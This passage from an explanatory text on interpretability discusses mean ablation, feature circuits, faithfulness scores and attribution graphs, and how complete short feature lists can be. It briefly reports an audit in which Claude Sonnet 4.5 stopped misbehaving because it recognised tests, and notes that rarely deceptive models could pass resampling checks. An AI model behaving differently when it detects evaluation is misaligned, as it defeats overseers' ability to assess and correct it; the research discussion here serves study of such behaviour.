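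Many studies instead freeze the activations outside J at their average values, a method called **mean ablation**. If J lies in one layer, the frozen network again depends only on J, so how often it disagrees with the original also bounds the error. Gao and colleagues use mean ablation to check their circuits but consider it an imperfect measure. They expect full confidence to require a form of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent.

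The resampling test also applies to the claim Elhage and colleagues wanted to make, that deception features play no part in some behaviour. We redraw only those features, keep all the others fixed, and count how often the behaviour changes. But a model that deceives only in rare circumstances could easily pass.

### Choosing the features to keep

With ten million features, there are about 4 × 10¹²¹ possible lists of 20, too many to test them all. *Sparse Feature Circuits* ranks features by their effect on the output. For example, after the prompt "The teacher", the model should give "is" a higher probability than "are". A feature's effect is how much the relative probability of the two words changes when we replace the feature's value with the one it has on "The teachers".

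Running the network separately for every feature would take too long, so we can estimate all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each feature's value by the gradient of the preference with respect to that feature. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses a slower but more accurate variant that averages gradients at ten points between the two values. It then keeps the features whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold.

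Ranking features by their individual effects has the same weaknesses as ranking variables by their individual influences. If two features are copies and either is enough, replacing one has no effect, so we may drop both. We can avoid this by removing features one at a time and remeasuring the effects after each removal. Once the first copy is gone, the second has a large effect and stays on the list. Gao and colleagues instead choose all the nodes together. They train a mask that switches nodes on or off, with one penalty for task errors and another for the number of nodes left on.

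No ranking helps with a function like the address function, because there is no short list to find.

### How many features have studies needed?

Researchers have studied subject–verb agreement most in this way. The model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". *Sparse Feature Circuits* measures **faithfulness**, the share of the model's average preference for the right verb that remains when everything outside the list is frozen at its average. A score of 0 matches freezing the whole model, and 1 matches the original model. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the preference, where a node is a feature or an error term at one position in the text. When neurons replaced features, recovering half took about 1,500 nodes.

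Arora and colleagues found that neurons do much better than this suggests. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons give nearly perfect faithfulness on the same task. Earlier comparisons had used the output of each layer after its final linear map, which mixes the neurons together. Reading the neurons before that map made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of computing gradients closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. The apparent length of a feature list can therefore depend heavily on the method that produced it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* goes further and argues that many transcoder features are essentially neurons.

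The shortest lists come from the weight-sparse transformers. One of these networks needs 12 nodes and 9 connections to decide whether a string in Python code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string.

Other studies draw an **attribution graph**, which shows how strongly the active features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. *Cross-Layer TopK* measures the share of influence from prompt to output that passes through features rather than error terms. Its best transcoder reaches 0.617, averaged over 100 prompts. At 360 active features per token, a 20-token prompt activates about 7,200.

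| Study | Behaviour | Size of the list | What the list recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Feature Circuits* | subject–verb agreement, Pythia-70M | fewer than 100 nodes | most of the average preference |
| *Sparse Feature Circuits* | agreement across a relative clause, Pythia-70M | 86 nodes | 21% of the average preference |
| Arora and colleagues | subject–verb agreement, Llama 3.1 8B | about 200 neurons | nearly all of the average preference |
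| Gao and colleagues | closing a string, weight-sparse transformer | 12 nodes | nearly perfect performance |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | 100 separate prompts | about 360 active features per token | 62% of the influence on the output |

The 86 nodes in the second row form the circuit that the researchers interpreted by hand. They set a high threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable, but this lost four fifths of the effect. Gao and colleagues similarly complain that circuits of this kind need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour.

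None of the percentages in the table is an error rate in the sense of the junta theorems. Suppose the model's preference for the right verb is 2 on every input, and freezing everything lowers it to 0. A list that leaves a preference of 0.42 on every input has a faithfulness of 0.21, yet the model still picks the right verb every time. Another list might give a preference of 4 on two thirds of the inputs and −2 on the rest. The average is 2, so the faithfulness is 1, although the model picks the wrong verb on a third of the inputs.

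The samples are also too small to bound the error tightly. Arora and colleagues evaluate each version of the task on 40 held-out pairs of sentences. Even if the list and the model chose the same verb in 40 independent trials, the error could be as high as 7%.

Attribution graphs are also limited because each describes only one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps the 7,500 most influential features for a prompt before pruning further, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the output. These lists resemble the set of variables that a pseudo-junta depends on for one input. That set can be small even when no short list of variables covers all inputs.

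A short list of features can be useful without being complete. *Sparse Feature Circuits* describes a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses as examples. A person examined the 67 features in its circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, for instance because they promoted words associated with women. Switching those 55 off raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 62% to 88.5%, and reduced how often the classifier's answers matched gender from 87% to 54%, close to chance.

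### Why trained networks might have short lists

The enormous variable counts in Friedgut's theorem come from functions that mathematicians constructed as worst cases. Training need not produce such functions. For example, the transformers that learned the parity of four bits out of 40 depended on four inputs, although the theorem allows far more.

Progress on circuits also gives some reason for optimism. Leo Gao compares the weight-sparse results with a 2022 circuit for a simple behaviour of an ordinary language model. The older circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out a large part of the network. The weight-sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they come from networks trained to be simple, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as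 ordinary networks for the same ability. Gao and colleagues have only preliminary results on applying their method to ordinary networks.

Sometimes a single direction has a large effect. DeepMind's team cites an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that had stopped misbehaving in existing tests because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted one vector associated with recognising tests, its misbehaviour rate rose from 0% to about 8%. That direction is influential, but a list of influential variables can be incomplete, as with the address bits of the address function.

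The behaviours in these studies were also not chosen at random. Gao and colleagues designed their 20 tasks to be simple and unambiguous, and manually interpreted the three circuits that looked simplest. They expect complex behaviours in more capable models to produce extremely large circuits, and acknowledge that some behaviours may have no simple description.

### Look-up tables and programs

Much of what a language model does resembles looking something up. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about people who are mentioned less than once per million words of text. Suppose a model refuses to give out private people's home addresses. If it uses a different feature for each person, each refusal has a short explanation, but the list of features for the whole behaviour includes one for every private person the model has information about. If a later layer combines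 these into a single "private person" feature, the list at that layer has one entry. The length of the list therefore depends on the layer, and the one-entry list doesn't show which people the model treats as private.

*Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* gives an extreme case. A small network stores which first names go with which last names, and two neurons are enough for any number of pairs. Listing those two neurons tells us almost nothing about which names go together, because all of that information is in their exact activations and the weights applied to them.

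Some features make no sense by themselves. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* compares them to the counter in a program's loop, which we can understand only if we know what the program does with it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* takes a similar view of the features for dangerous topics that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Although those features changed the model's outputs in the expected ways, the study says that a truly satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding their circuits. It also says that it does not show any of the features to be useful for safety.

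The circuit for nested lists in the weight-sparse transformers shows how much the connections add to a list of features. Such a list would include detectors for opening brackets, a measure of depth and a threshold. Gao and colleagues also found that the network computes depth by averaging the bracket detectors over the whole preceding text. From this they predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment would make the network close too many brackets, and that a very long list would make it close too few. Both attacks worked, and the second also worked on ordinary networks of similar ability. The same list of features could pass a resampling test on everyday code without either failure appearing.
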